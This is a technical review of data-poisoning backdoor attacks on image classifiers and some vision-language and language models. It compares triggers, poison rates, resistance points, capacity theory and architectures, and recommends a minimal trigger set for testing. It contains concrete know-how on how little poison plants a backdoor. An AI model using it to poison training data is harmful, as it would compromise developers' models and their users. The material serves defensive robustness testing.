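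*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) compared the two families with only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Triggers that replaced pixels in a small area reached about 90%, while blended ones covering the whole image stayed below 80%. The proposed reason is that an image-wide pattern interferes with the features of the object itself. But this attack sends each source class to a particular one of several target classes, so the network has to recognise the object as well as the trigger. This interference should do less harm in the usual attack, which has a single target class.

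Most of the differences between triggers disappear when a large share of the data is poisoned. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy poisoned 10% of the data and trained ResNet-50 with a range of triggers. The success rates before any defence were as follows.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97% | 96% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 99.97% |
| Simulated physical patch | 99.99% | 89% |
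| Clean-label patch | 99% | 97% |
| Dynamic (varies between images) | 94% | 10% |
| Distributed (several separate parts) | 88% | not reported |
| Input-aware (computed for each image) | 98% | not reported |
| Semantic (a natural-looking object) | not reported | 92% |

The dynamic trigger scores only 10% on ImageNet-10, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. A network unaffected by the trigger would score about the same if the test included target-class images, so the network probably never learned the backdoor. The same paper's table of defences still counts this result in its averages.

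How visible a trigger must be is a separate question from how much of the picture it covers. Truong and colleagues tested transparency in a separate experiment of 432 runs, although Abad and colleagues object that it examined opacity in only one specific setting. *A4O* (2025) reports that when researchers lowered the strength of three triggers in steps, including a warp and a blended pattern, attack success declined and then dropped sharply once the trigger became too weak. Testing a single transparency value therefore reveals little, because the tester can't tell whether it lies just above the drop or far from it.

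The trigger strength at which attack success drops also varies. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), which tested vision-language models (models that take a picture and respond in text), noise of at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps failed as a trigger, while stronger noise worked. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) achieved about 90% attack success on image classifiers with a chessboard pattern of only 3 brightness steps, but the researchers had raised the poison rate for each trigger until it reached that level. A regular pattern is presumably also easier to learn than noise.

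Their procedure sensibly fixes the success rate and compares how much poison each trigger needs to reach it. A developer can then compare that amount with what an outsider could plausibly upload. Most studies instead fix the amount of poison and compare success rates, which makes faint triggers look harmless at low poisoning rates and all triggers look alike at high ones.

Coarse image-wide patterns may work better than fine ones. *FreqDoor* (2026) tested a backdoored vision-language model with only part of the trigger in the image. The coarse (slowly varying) part alone activated the backdoor in 50.4% of cases, the medium part in 4.0% and the fine part in 3.2%. The fine part was much harder to see. The model had been trained on the complete trigger, so a network trained only on a fine pattern might still learn it. The result is consistent with the success of the sine wave, which is a coarse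 pattern.

Some evidence suggests that networks process patches and image-wide triggers differently. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined vision transformers, which cut a picture into tiles and process them together. With WaNet, SSBA and another faint trigger, information about the trigger reached the part of the network that produces the label in earlier layers than with fixed visible patterns. The suggested reason is that the network can detect a slight change to the whole image in each tile separately, but has to look in a particular place for a patch. A defence tuned on patches could therefore miss image-wide triggers, which is a good reason to test with both.

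A trigger can be something that clean images already contain. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) used natural variation, mostly in colour, as the trigger and left the poisoned training images unmodified, so searching them for a foreign pattern would find nothing. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate on a ResNet-family network was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. This attack is too elaborate for a routine test, but a clean result on simpler triggers does not rule it out.

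### Physical objects

An attacker who can't edit a camera's images has to put the trigger in front of the camera. *FIGhost* (2025), on traffic signs, notes that digital triggers are hard to use this way and that weather, light and similar conditions easily disrupt them. An object left on a sign also affects every vehicle that passes, and someone has to go back to remove it.

Real objects do work as triggers, though. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) studies face recognition with seven everyday objects as triggers. No suitable photographs existed, so the researchers took at least 144 pictures of each volunteer wearing the objects and 40 without. In their summary of this line of work, Abbasi and colleagues say that real objects can be highly effective under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

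An attacker can poison the training data with digitally edited images, so a tester needs a camera only for the attack test. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) cites two studies in which researchers poisoned the data this way and then activated the backdoor with real objects, such as traffic cones in front of a lane-detection system. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), wearable objects blended into training pictures at a transparency of 0.2 to 0.4 gave a success rate of 99.95% when two of them appeared together.

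That test should vary distance and angle. *DETOUR* (2026) used a mug as the trigger for object detectors. Its poisoned images showed the mug from several sides, at different sizes and in different places. The backdoor worked wherever the mug appeared and over a range of distances. An attack trained on one view of the mug would presumably have been weaker, so a test with a single view may underestimate a careful attacker.

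Everyday objects used as triggers can also set off the backdoor by accident, because people wear things like sunglasses in ordinary life. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) tested whether other objects set it off too, using 8,104 photographs in addition to 3,344 clean ones and 9,790 with one of seven triggers. All the photographs show the same ten volunteers, nine of them men, so the results may not carry over to a larger and more varied group of faces.

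### A minimal set

Three triggers are now almost standard: an opaque patch, the same patch at a transparency of 0.2, and WaNet. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses them as "qualitatively different" kinds. They are a good starting point, but the two patches are the same size, and neither covers the whole image. The following set fills those gaps with little extra work.

- **An opaque square in a corner, about a tenth of the image width, in a colour that is rare there.** Nearly every study includes something like it, so the result is comparable with published ones. It also checks the test itself. If even this trigger fails with 10% of the data poisoned, the tester should suspect a mistake in the set-up before crediting the pipeline.
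- **The same square at half the width.** Success can jump between two sizes that look much alike. If the large square succeeds and the small one fails, the pipeline's exposure depends on how conspicuous a patch the attacker dares to use.
- **A coarse pattern blended over the whole image, at two or more transparency values.** The sine wave is easy to reproduce from its formula. On CIFAR-10 it beat the square, and a test with squares alone would have missed the stronger attack.
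- **A slight warp such as WaNet, with at least 5% of the data poisoned.** It adds no pattern at all, so it exposes defences that only look for one. At lower rates it may fail for lack of poison, and the failure would look like resistance.
- **A physical object, if the model will receive pictures from a camera.** The tester should photograph it at several distances and angles, and include similar objects to count false alarms. Where that is too expensive, a square at a random place in each image is a rough substitute, since it at least removes the fixed position that a real attacker couldn't count on.

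## How many poisoned images, and from which classes

A poison rate of 5% or 10% can be a share of the target class or of the whole training set. On a dataset with ten equal classes, the same rate gives ten times as many poisoned images if it refers to the whole set, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

### Two poison rates

Truong and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the target class, which they call $\lambda$. If $n_t$ of the $N$ training images belong to the target class, the attacker uses $\lambda n_t$ poisoned images, and the overall poison rate is

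$$p = \frac{\lambda\, n_t}{N}$$

Suppose the target class is daisy, which has 710 images in Flowers. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the attacker replaces 71 daisies with triggered pictures of other flowers, all labelled "daisy". If these come from the other four classes in proportion to their size, about 21 are dandelions, since dandelions make up 980 of the 3,293 other pictures. The five classes have 4,003 images in total, so $p = 71/4{,}003 = 1.8\%$. The denominator in the printed formula for $p$ is ambiguous, but the values in Truong and colleagues' table are consistent with dividing by the size of the whole training set. Dividing by the 3,293 pictures of other flowers would give 2.2%.

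The same $\lambda$ can mean different amounts of poison. At $\lambda = 0.1$, $p$ is 1.7% if the target class is sunflower and 2.4% if it is dandelion. The number of classes affects $p$ far more than the choice of target class does. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 images in each of its 1,000 classes, so $\lambda = 0.1$ comes to 128 images, or 0.01% of the dataset. $\lambda$ is more useful for judging whether someone would notice the poison, because at $\lambda = 0.1$ a person checking the daisies would find that one in ten is false. To measure the attacker's effort, $p$ or the number of poisoned images is more useful.

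### How success grows with the poison rate

Truong and colleagues varied the poison rate for NasNet on CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target class. The sine wave trigger already worked at 2%, while the randomly placed square needed a far higher rate. The 2% is presumably a share of the target class, as in their other experiments. If so, only about 60 images with the sine wave were left for training after the split.

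If 60 poisoned images are enough on CIFAR-10, the sine wave's poor result on Flowers is less likely to be due to too few poisoned images and more likely to be due to the texture of the photographs. This evidence is weak because it comes from one network and one target class.

The random square probably needs more images because the network has to learn to recognise it anywhere in the image. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports something similar for models that learn to match pictures with captions. With fewer than about 300 poisoned examples, or 0.01% of the dataset, a patch in a fixed place worked better than one placed at random. With more examples, the fixed patch hardly improved, while randomly placed patches became far more effective. A test at a single poison rate could therefore favour either placement.

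### One source class or all of them

An attacker can take the poisoned images from a single source class (one-to-one) or from every class except the target (many-to-one). On CIFAR-10 at $\lambda = 0.1$, the network trains on about 305 poisoned images either way, which might be all dogs or about 34 from each of nine classes. For ResNet-50, Truong and colleagues report a success rate of 58% with one-to-one poisoning and 97% with many-to-one. They give no spread for the many-to-one figure, but a gap of 39 points is too large to attribute to chance.

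Part of this may come from the test. As published, the attack test excludes only the target class, and nothing indicates that the one-to-one models were tested only on their own source class. If they were tested on all nine remaining classes, eight of those had never carried the trigger during training. A network that had learned perfectly to label triggered dogs as trucks, but no other triggered images, would then score one in nine, or 11%.

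The 58% therefore probably means that the trigger often worked on images from outside the source class too. If it succeeded on 97% of source-class images, it must have averaged about 53% on the other eight classes to give 58% overall. In that case, one-to-one poisoning may work just as well as many-to-one on the source class and about half as well on the rest. If the test used only source-class images, however, one-to-one poisoning is much weaker than many-to-one. The published figures are not enough to tell which case is true.

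One-to-one poisoning worked almost perfectly for every pair of digits in Gu and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiments, so it is not weak in general. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by reporting attack success separately for each true class, which takes no extra training. An average over all signs would understate the danger from an attacker who only wants a stop sign to pass as a speed limit sign.

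### The resistance point

These experiments measure attack success at a chosen poison rate, whereas *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) looks for the lowest rate at which a backdoor becomes effective. It trains the same pipeline repeatedly with different amounts of poison and plots attack success against $p$. The curve rises steeply and then levels off, and the resistance point is the inflection point, where the rise begins to slow. An attacker needs more poison to backdoor a pipeline with a higher resistance point.

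It is hard to locate an inflection point from a few noisy measurements, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest a shortcut, the rate at which success is halfway between its lowest and highest values. With $A(p)$ for attack success at rate $p$, the halfway value is

$$\frac{A(0) + A(1)}{2}$$

The formula printed in the paper is $0.5\,(A(1) - A(0))$, which is half the range, not its midpoint. If success rises from 10% with no poisoned images to 100% with only poisoned images, the midpoint is 55% but the formula gives 45%. The paper's experiments used half the maximum, which would be 50% here. On a steep curve, all three thresholds correspond to nearly the same poison rate.

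Nobody can run this audit for every possible trigger, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use one designed to be easy to learn. It is a patch of random noise that covers 5% of the image and always appears with the same label. They reason that if a pipeline fails to learn this patch at some poison rate, it won't learn a realistic backdoor at that rate either, so the lowest rate at which it learns the patch is a lower bound for realistic backdoors. On CIFAR-10 the patch is a strip of noise about five pixels high, possibly in only one colour channel.

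The audit of ResNet-18 used 27 models, with poisoning rates from 0.001% to 1%. Each CIFAR-10 model took 8 to 10 minutes to train, so all 27 would take about four hours on one graphics card. On ImageNet, they would take about three days. The image counts in the last column follow from the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Training images | Resistance point | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 |
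| FashionMNIST (greyscale clothing) | 60,000 | 0.035% | 21 |
| CelebA-Smile (faces, smiling or not) | 162,770 | 0.031% | 50 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,281,167 | 0.004% | 51 |

For FashionMNIST the paper's text gives 0.27%, but two of its tables give 0.035%.

Three images is strikingly few, but the figure is imprecise. The audit picks images at random from the whole dataset, including the target class, and an image that already has the target label teaches the network little about the trigger. With ten equal classes, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three already has the target label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report no spread for these figures, so another random draw might well have given two or six.

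### Whether the patch is really the easiest trigger

To check the lower bound, they strengthened four other attacks so that each would need less poison, then measured the attacks' resistance points on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Resistance point | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch over 5% of the image | 0.006% | 3 |
| Narcissus, a clean-label pattern | 0.018% | 9 |
| Patch with two target labels, depending on the true class | 0.053% | about 27 |
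| Single pixel | 0.194% | 97 |
| Patch that moves and changes size | 0.256% | 128 |

All four needed more poison than the noise patch, which is consistent with the claim. But each has something that makes the attack harder, such as a tiny trigger, a true label or a more complicated task. None combines a plain pattern spread over the whole image with a false label, as the sine wave that outperformed the square on CIFAR-10 did. Narcissus comes closest, and it needed only nine images even though it kept the true labels. With false labels, it might need no more than the patch.

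Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's curves show that larger triggers need less poison. They call such triggers "pointless", because an adversarial patch covering 2% to 10% of the image can fool an unpoisoned model. This argument is convincing for a sticker covered in noise, but less so for everyday objects. A poisoner can choose a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, which may well cover more than 5% of a cropped face, whereas an adversarial patch rarely looks like anything people wear. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also leave out patterns that clean images already contain and triggers derived from knowledge of the model, so "any realistic backdoor" covers less than the phrase suggests.

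Two of their supporting comparisons are weaker than they appear. Another group's "few-shot" attack needs eight poisoned images and the patch needs three, but they call the attack an order of magnitude weaker because they compare 0.08% of a two-class version of CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 training images, with 0.006% of the full dataset. They also list the poison rates in published attacks, which run from 0.05% to 50%, but researchers chose those rates, and many of the attacks would have worked with less. For example, the list gives 10% for *BadNets*, whereas *BaDExpert* found 0.3% enough for a patch on CIFAR-10.

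The patch is therefore best treated as a convenient standard for comparing pipelines, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also use it to search for safer training settings. The absolute figure of three images gives a developer little to act on, since no upload quota would stop someone from contributing three pictures. The results for harder triggers are more practical, because a quota well below 97 images per contributor would at least make it difficult for one person to plant the single-pixel backdoor in a dataset of this size.

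### Number or share

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude from the percentages that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are easier to poison than the two simpler datasets. By number of images, CIFAR-10 is still the easiest, but ImageNet is the hardest, tied with the face dataset. Whether a large dataset protects a model depends on whether the attacker must poison a certain share of the data or only a certain number of images. These four datasets can't show which is true, because they also differ in classes, image size and training.

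A proper test of number against share keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed and adds clean ones. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* did this with its image-caption models. With 300 poisoned examples, attack success was the same whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or 3 million, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, success stayed high up to a million examples and declined at two and three million. For these models, the number mattered much more than the share, but the share still had some effect.

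*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons captions instead of pictures, kept the poisoned share fixed while the dataset grew. Attack success rose quickly until there were enough poisoned examples and then levelled off, as one would expect if their number matters rather than their share. The number required still depended on the data, with a noisier collection of captions needing more poisoned examples. For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

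The closest experiment on image classifiers is by Schwarzschild and colleagues, who poisoned 1% of datasets of different sizes. The clean-label backdoor became far more successful as the dataset grew, which the share of poisoned images can't explain because it stayed the same, but they found no consistent trend across attacks. The larger datasets also contained more clean images, which produce a better classifier and probably mean more training steps, so even the backdoor result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned images.

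For simple triggers, the number of poisoned images probably matters more than their share of the training set. Clean images rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken the link the model learns between the trigger and the false label. Each poisoned image also comes up once per epoch, however large the dataset is. A direct test would take little compute. A tester could use the same 50 images with a black square and a false label throughout, increase the number of clean images from 5,000 to 50,000 in steps, and repeat each step about five times. Nobody seems to have published this test for an ordinary image classifier.

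### When one image is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025; revised and retitled 2026) proves that a single poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The 2026 revision extends the proof from two-layer networks to deeper ones.

In the linear case, the attacker sees none of the training images. But they know the size $n$ of the dataset, the greatest length $R$ of any image vector, the learning algorithm and its regularisation setting $C$, and a bound $B$ on the classifier's output. The attacker picks a random direction and creates one example of length $r$ in that direction, with the target label. The trigger adds $B$ times this example to an image. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every training image. Let $\tau$ be an upper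 limit on the absolute cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and any training image.

The classifier's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples. Until the classifier fits the poisoned example, which means giving it a score of at least 1, that example adds $Cr^2$ to its own score. The clean images together can subtract at most $Cn\tau Rr$. The backdoor is therefore certain to take hold if

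$$r^2 - n\tau R\,r > \frac{1}{C}$$

For a large dataset, the length $r$ of the poisoned example has to be at least about $n\tau R$, where $R$ is the length of the longest real image. For CIFAR-10, with $n = 50{,}000$ images of 3,072 values each, the largest cosine $\tau$ between an image and a random direction would be about 0.08. The guarantee then requires a poisoned example some 4,000 times as long as the longest real image, which is too large for an image file to store.

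Far less was enough in practice. Peinemann and colleagues trained a network with five fully connected hidden layers to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. One poisoned example, no longer than the longest clean image, gave an attack success rate of 100%. But the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. Adding it to a photograph would almost certainly push pixels outside the range an image file can store, so an attacker who has to submit an ordinary picture couldn't use it.

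The proof for networks also depends on very strong triggers. It covers ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that most networks add in each layer), whose output doubles when the input doubles. If the trigger is strong enough, the original image is only a small disturbance of the poisoned example, and the network responds to the example. The proof further assumes very wide layers, training that moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values, and an attacker who knows how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example. The convolutional networks that most developers use for photographs don't meet these conditions. Peinemann and colleagues also don't establish whether someone checking the data would notice the poisoned example.

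The inequality still helps to explain when the number matters and when the share does. With $k$ copies of the poisoned example, the same reasoning gives

$$k > \frac{1}{Cr^2} + n\,\frac{\tau R}{r}$$

The first term is a fixed number of examples, and the second is a fixed share of the dataset. If no clean image overlaps with the trigger, for instance because the trigger is a pixel that is black in every clean image, $\tau$ is zero and the size of the dataset doesn't matter. Otherwise, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success grows with the dataset. This is a worst-case bound for linear models, but it fits the image-caption results, in which 75 examples were enough for a million images and too few for three million. A developer who audits a small sample of a large dataset should therefore repeat the audit at a second size before applying either the number or the percentage to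 the full dataset.

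## Comparing architectures

Some networks learn backdoors more readily than others, but in most published comparisons the networks were also trained differently, and the ranking changes from one test to the next. The differences are usually largest when few training images are poisoned and shrink as the number grows. Architecture therefore seems to affect how many poisoned images an attacker needs more than whether the attack is possible.

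### ResNet-50 and the two NasNets

Truong and colleagues tested four triggers on each network. The averages over the triggers are as follows, with accuracy on clean validation images.

| Network | Flowers: attack success | Flowers: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47% | 88% | 70% | 73% | 14.6 |
| NasNet | 37% | 87% | 49% | 93% | 17.35 |
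| NasNet-Mobile | 19% | 83% | 51% | 87% | 26.5 |

ResNet-50 looks the most vulnerable on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it classified only 73% of clean images correctly, 20 percentage points less than NasNet. NasNet had the same small training split, so that can't be the reason. ResNets normally do much better on this dataset, and Abad and colleagues reached 97% with ResNet-152 while keeping most of its layers fixed. Something probably went wrong in training ResNet-50, perhaps because the learning rate was too low or the images were left at their original 32 pixels.

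Poor training could raise or lower the attack success rate, and it is hard to say which. A poorly trained network has only weak evidence for the true class, so the trigger has less to outweigh, but the network has also had less chance to learn the trigger. Ordinary mistakes account for only about 3 percentage points of the 70% attack success rate, but that rate is still poor evidence about the effect of ResNet-50's design.

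The networks also trained for different numbers of epochs. NasNet-Mobile trained longest and had the lowest success rate on Flowers, so extra training does not obviously explain its result. But Truong and colleagues tuned each network for accuracy, so the learning rates may also have differed, and an epoch changes a network less at a lower learning rate.

Flowers allows a fairer comparison between ResNet-50 and NasNet because they were about equally accurate there, but their 10-point gap is not stable. With the black square, ResNet-50 led by 75% to 65% in one experiment and by 72% to 71% in another. On CIFAR-10, the two networks tied at 74% with the black square, and more than half of the 21-point gap comes from the low-variance trigger, which NasNet hardly learned.

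The evidence for NasNet-Mobile's resistance is stronger on Flowers. Its attack success rates with the square were 33% and 35% in the two experiments, about half those of the larger networks. On CIFAR-10, its rate was 67%, not far below theirs. The amount of poison might explain this, since each network trained on about 50 poisoned images for Flowers, averaged over the target classes, compared with about 300 for CIFAR-10. If a small network needs more examples to learn a trigger, its success rate would be well below the larger networks' on Flowers and closer to theirs on CIFAR-10. This is only a guess, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

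### AlexNet and the effect of frozen layers

Abad and colleagues compared VGG-19, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, VGG-19 was more vulnerable than the others, but ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet became equally vulnerable as the poison rate rose, so these three networks differ mainly in how much poisoned data an attack requires.

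With AlexNet, by contrast, attack success was close to 0% when the researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only the last layer. They then gradually unfroze the network, working backwards from the last layer, and at some point attack success jumped.

The paper is inconsistent about where the jump occurred. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, followed by three fully connected layers, which classify it. According to one passage, the backdoor began to work once all three fully connected layers were free to change, but the same passage places the jump at the seventh of the network's sixteen groups of weights, which belongs to a convolutional layer. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of which layers stayed frozen in the main experiments.

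If unfreezing the fully connected layers was enough for the network to learn the backdoor, the frozen features already carried a usable signal of the trigger, but the last layer alone couldn't detect it. If the convolutional layers also had to change, the signal in the features was probably too weak.

Even after unfreezing, attack success on AlexNet was mostly low, except for large squares on MNIST and squares in the middle of CIFAR-10 images. The ranking was reversed for the CIFAR-10 squares, because AlexNet learned small black and white ones that the other three networks did not. AlexNet was therefore the most robust only on average over the triggers in this study, and different trigger positions could have changed that average.

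Abad and colleagues suggest that networks with more capacity are more vulnerable because they can encode more patterns, even from a small part of the dataset, but the sizes of the four networks only partly fit this explanation. VGG-19 has the most neurons. However, a standard AlexNet has about 61 million weights, roughly as many as ResNet-152 and nine times as many as GoogLeNet, and both of those learned the backdoor more easily. The number of trainable weights in the last layer doesn't explain the difference between AlexNet and VGG-19 either, because that layer takes in 4,096 values in both. Unfreezing AlexNet increased the number of weights that training could change, but not the size of the network.

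Their other suggestion is dropout, which randomly switches off some of the values passing between layers during training. AlexNet applies dropout to the output of its convolutional layers, while VGG-19 applies it only after a fully connected layer. AlexNet's dropout might therefore erase the faint trace of a small square. Dropout alone can't explain the jump, because the dropout layers were present both before and after unfreezing, but it could explain why AlexNet still lagged afterwards. The researchers say they are not certain of this, and repeating the test on AlexNet without dropout would be a simple check.

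A difference in the set-up may matter more than either. VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values at many points in the network, and the researchers left these layers trainable. AlexNet has none. The other three could therefore strengthen or weaken features at almost every depth, while AlexNet, with only its last layer trainable, could only reweight its final features. Freezing batch normalisation in VGG-19 would show how much of the gap comes from this difference. If attack success on VGG-19 then fell to AlexNet's level, the comparison would provide little evidence about the two designs.

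Abad and colleagues also conclude that backdoors are easier to plant in a network trained from scratch. Their evidence is indirect, because all their networks started from pretrained weights. They observed that one network became easier to backdoor when more of its layers could change.

### The capacity argument

The idea that large networks are more vulnerable has some theory behind it, but the theory covers only part of the argument. The full argument has four steps:

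1. A classifier that has learned the clean images may have room for a second rule, which applies only to images with the trigger.
2. If there is room, an attacker can use it by adding poisoned examples.
3. If there is no room, the classifier can't learn a backdoor and still fit the clean images perfectly.
4. Larger networks have more room, so they are more vulnerable.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, made the first step precise and proved the second and third for problems with two classes. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of functions the learner can choose from, $h^*$ the correct classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean images. The memorisation capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of triggered inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, such that for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ some function $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

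$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

In words, the learner could give each of these sets any label and still classify clean images perfectly.

One of their examples uses numbers between 0 and 1 instead of images. Suppose the correct answer switches between yes and no $s$ times along the line, and the learner may use functions with up to $d$ switches. An exception in the middle of a "no" stretch requires two switches, one to enter it and one to leave, so the capacity is at least $\lfloor (d-s)/2 \rfloor$. If the task needs 2 switches and the learner may use 10, the capacity is at least four backdoors. Capacity depends on both the task and the learner, because a harder task uses more of the available switches.

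For linear classifiers, the capacity is at least the number of dimensions that the clean data leave unused. For example, a corner pixel that is black in every clean digit is one unused dimension. The classifier can give it any weight without changing its answer for a clean digit, so that pixel is an ideal trigger.

If the capacity is at least 1, a suitable trigger exists, and it is enough for the attacker to add a number of poisoned examples on the order of

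$$m \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the backdoor then works on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, is the largest number of points that functions in the set $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the set is. The number of clean images does not appear in the formula, which agrees with the evidence that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share.

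If the capacity is zero, the attack is impossible under the paper's definitions. This happens, for instance, when the classifier has a flat boundary through a fixed point and the clean data fill the whole space around that point. Any change to the boundary would then misclassify some clean data.

The proofs assume that $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect classifier and that the learner finds the function with the fewest training errors. An attack also counts as successful only if some function fits every clean and poisoned example, so zero capacity doesn't rule out a backdoor that slightly reduces accuracy. The theorems are only suggestive for deep networks with many classes, because training adjusts these networks gradually and they rarely classify perfectly. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* restated the theorems in 2025.

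The proof does not include the fourth step. A capacity of 1 is enough for one backdoor, and extra capacity only allows more backdoors at once. In the formula, $m$ grows with the VC dimension, so the guarantee requires more poisoned examples for a more flexible model. This doesn't show that large networks are safer, because $m$ is a sufficient number of examples, not the smallest number that works.

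Experiments suggest that a network needs very little capacity to learn a simple trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer side branch to a 16-layer network and averaged the predictions of the two. They trained the combined model on poisoned CIFAR-10 images for five epochs under each of five attacks. Early in training, the side branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network. In longer training, with extra loss terms that pushed the two to differ, the side branch's attack success rate stayed at 100% while its clean accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as random guessing.

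The conditions favoured the side branch, since Zhu and colleagues designed it to focus on conspicuous regions and poisoned 10% of the images by default. Even so, a network evidently doesn't have to be large, or good at its main task, to learn a trigger. The side branch had more difficulty capturing complicated triggers early on, so these may need more capacity. Practically every network in use has enough capacity for a plain square, so the differences between architectures with that trigger must have other causes, such as how strongly the existing features respond to the square.

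### Vision transformers

Vision transformers show the sharpest difference between small and large networks. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned tiny, small and base versions of the same design on ImageNet-1K with a patch trigger. The results below are without a defence.

| Network | Attack success, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 10% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 0.19% | 97.9% | 71% |
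| ViT-S | 0.15% | 98.1% | 79% |
| ViT-B | 97.0% | 97.3% | 82% |

Poisoning 1% of ImageNet-1K, about 12,800 images, left an almost perfect backdoor in ViT-B but practically none in the two smaller networks. With 10% poisoned, the difference disappeared. Testing at either rate alone would have missed that ViT-S can be backdoored but needs more poisoned images than ViT-B.

This fits the idea that smaller networks need more poison, but size can't be the whole explanation. ViT-S has about 22 million weights, three times as many as GoogLeNet, which learned a small white square from about 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning may have ended before the smaller transformers learned the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* describes fine-tuning two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, with 10% of the images poisoned. To get high enough success rates, the researchers trained for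 5 epochs with a patch and 20 with WaNet. Repeating the 1% test on ViT-S with longer training would show whether it resists the trigger or just learns it slowly.

ViT-B is not always easy to backdoor either. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* used ready-made ViT-B models from BackdoorBench. With 1% of the data poisoned, some had attack success rates of only about 40% to 70%. The researchers excluded one attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger because its success rate was below 5% on every available model. Yet a coarse sine wave, which is also low-frequency, was the strongest trigger for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so a ranking of triggers measured on convolutional networks may not hold for transformers.

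*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* cites BackdoorBench results in which defences that work well on convolutional networks perform much worse on transformers. Some of these defences search for suspicious neurons or convolutional channels, but a transformer can represent a feature as a combination of many values, none of which need look unusual on its own. Defences made for transformers have mostly searched for odd patterns in how the network weighs the tiles of an image against each other, which works for patch triggers but poorly for triggers spread over the whole image.

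Backdoors in transformers can be easy to remove for someone who knows the trigger. One study compared the network's internal values for the same images with and without the trigger and averaged the differences. It then altered the weights so that the network could no longer represent that average difference. Across 33 ViT-B models, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The only clear failure was with a blended trigger on CIFAR-100. A defender doesn't normally know the trigger, so this is not a usable defence, but it suggests that the hard part is finding the backdoor.

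At least one newer defence has worked on transformers. Zhu and colleagues trained the three ViTs with a side branch that absorbs the backdoor, then discarded the branch. Attack success was at most 1.3% at both poison rates, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 1.3 points. They tested the defence only against a patch trigger, the kind that transformer defences already handle best.

### Architectures found by automated search

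NASNet came from an automated search, in which a program tries many layouts and keeps those that perform well. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) compared ten such architectures, including NASNet, with seven designed by people. They trained all of them from scratch for 600 epochs with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, ResNet reached 96.6% accuracy and NASNet 97.0%, so this comparison avoids the large accuracy gap in Truong and colleagues' study.

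Pang and colleagues found that the searched architectures were more vulnerable to backdoors on all three datasets tested. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on nearly 100% of triggered images for most of these architectures and lowered their clean accuracy by less than 3 points. This appears to contradict the 2020 results, in which NasNet was less vulnerable than ResNet-50. But Pang and colleagues' attack adjusts the trigger and the model together, which requires control over training, whereas an attacker who can only poison data has to fix the trigger in advance.

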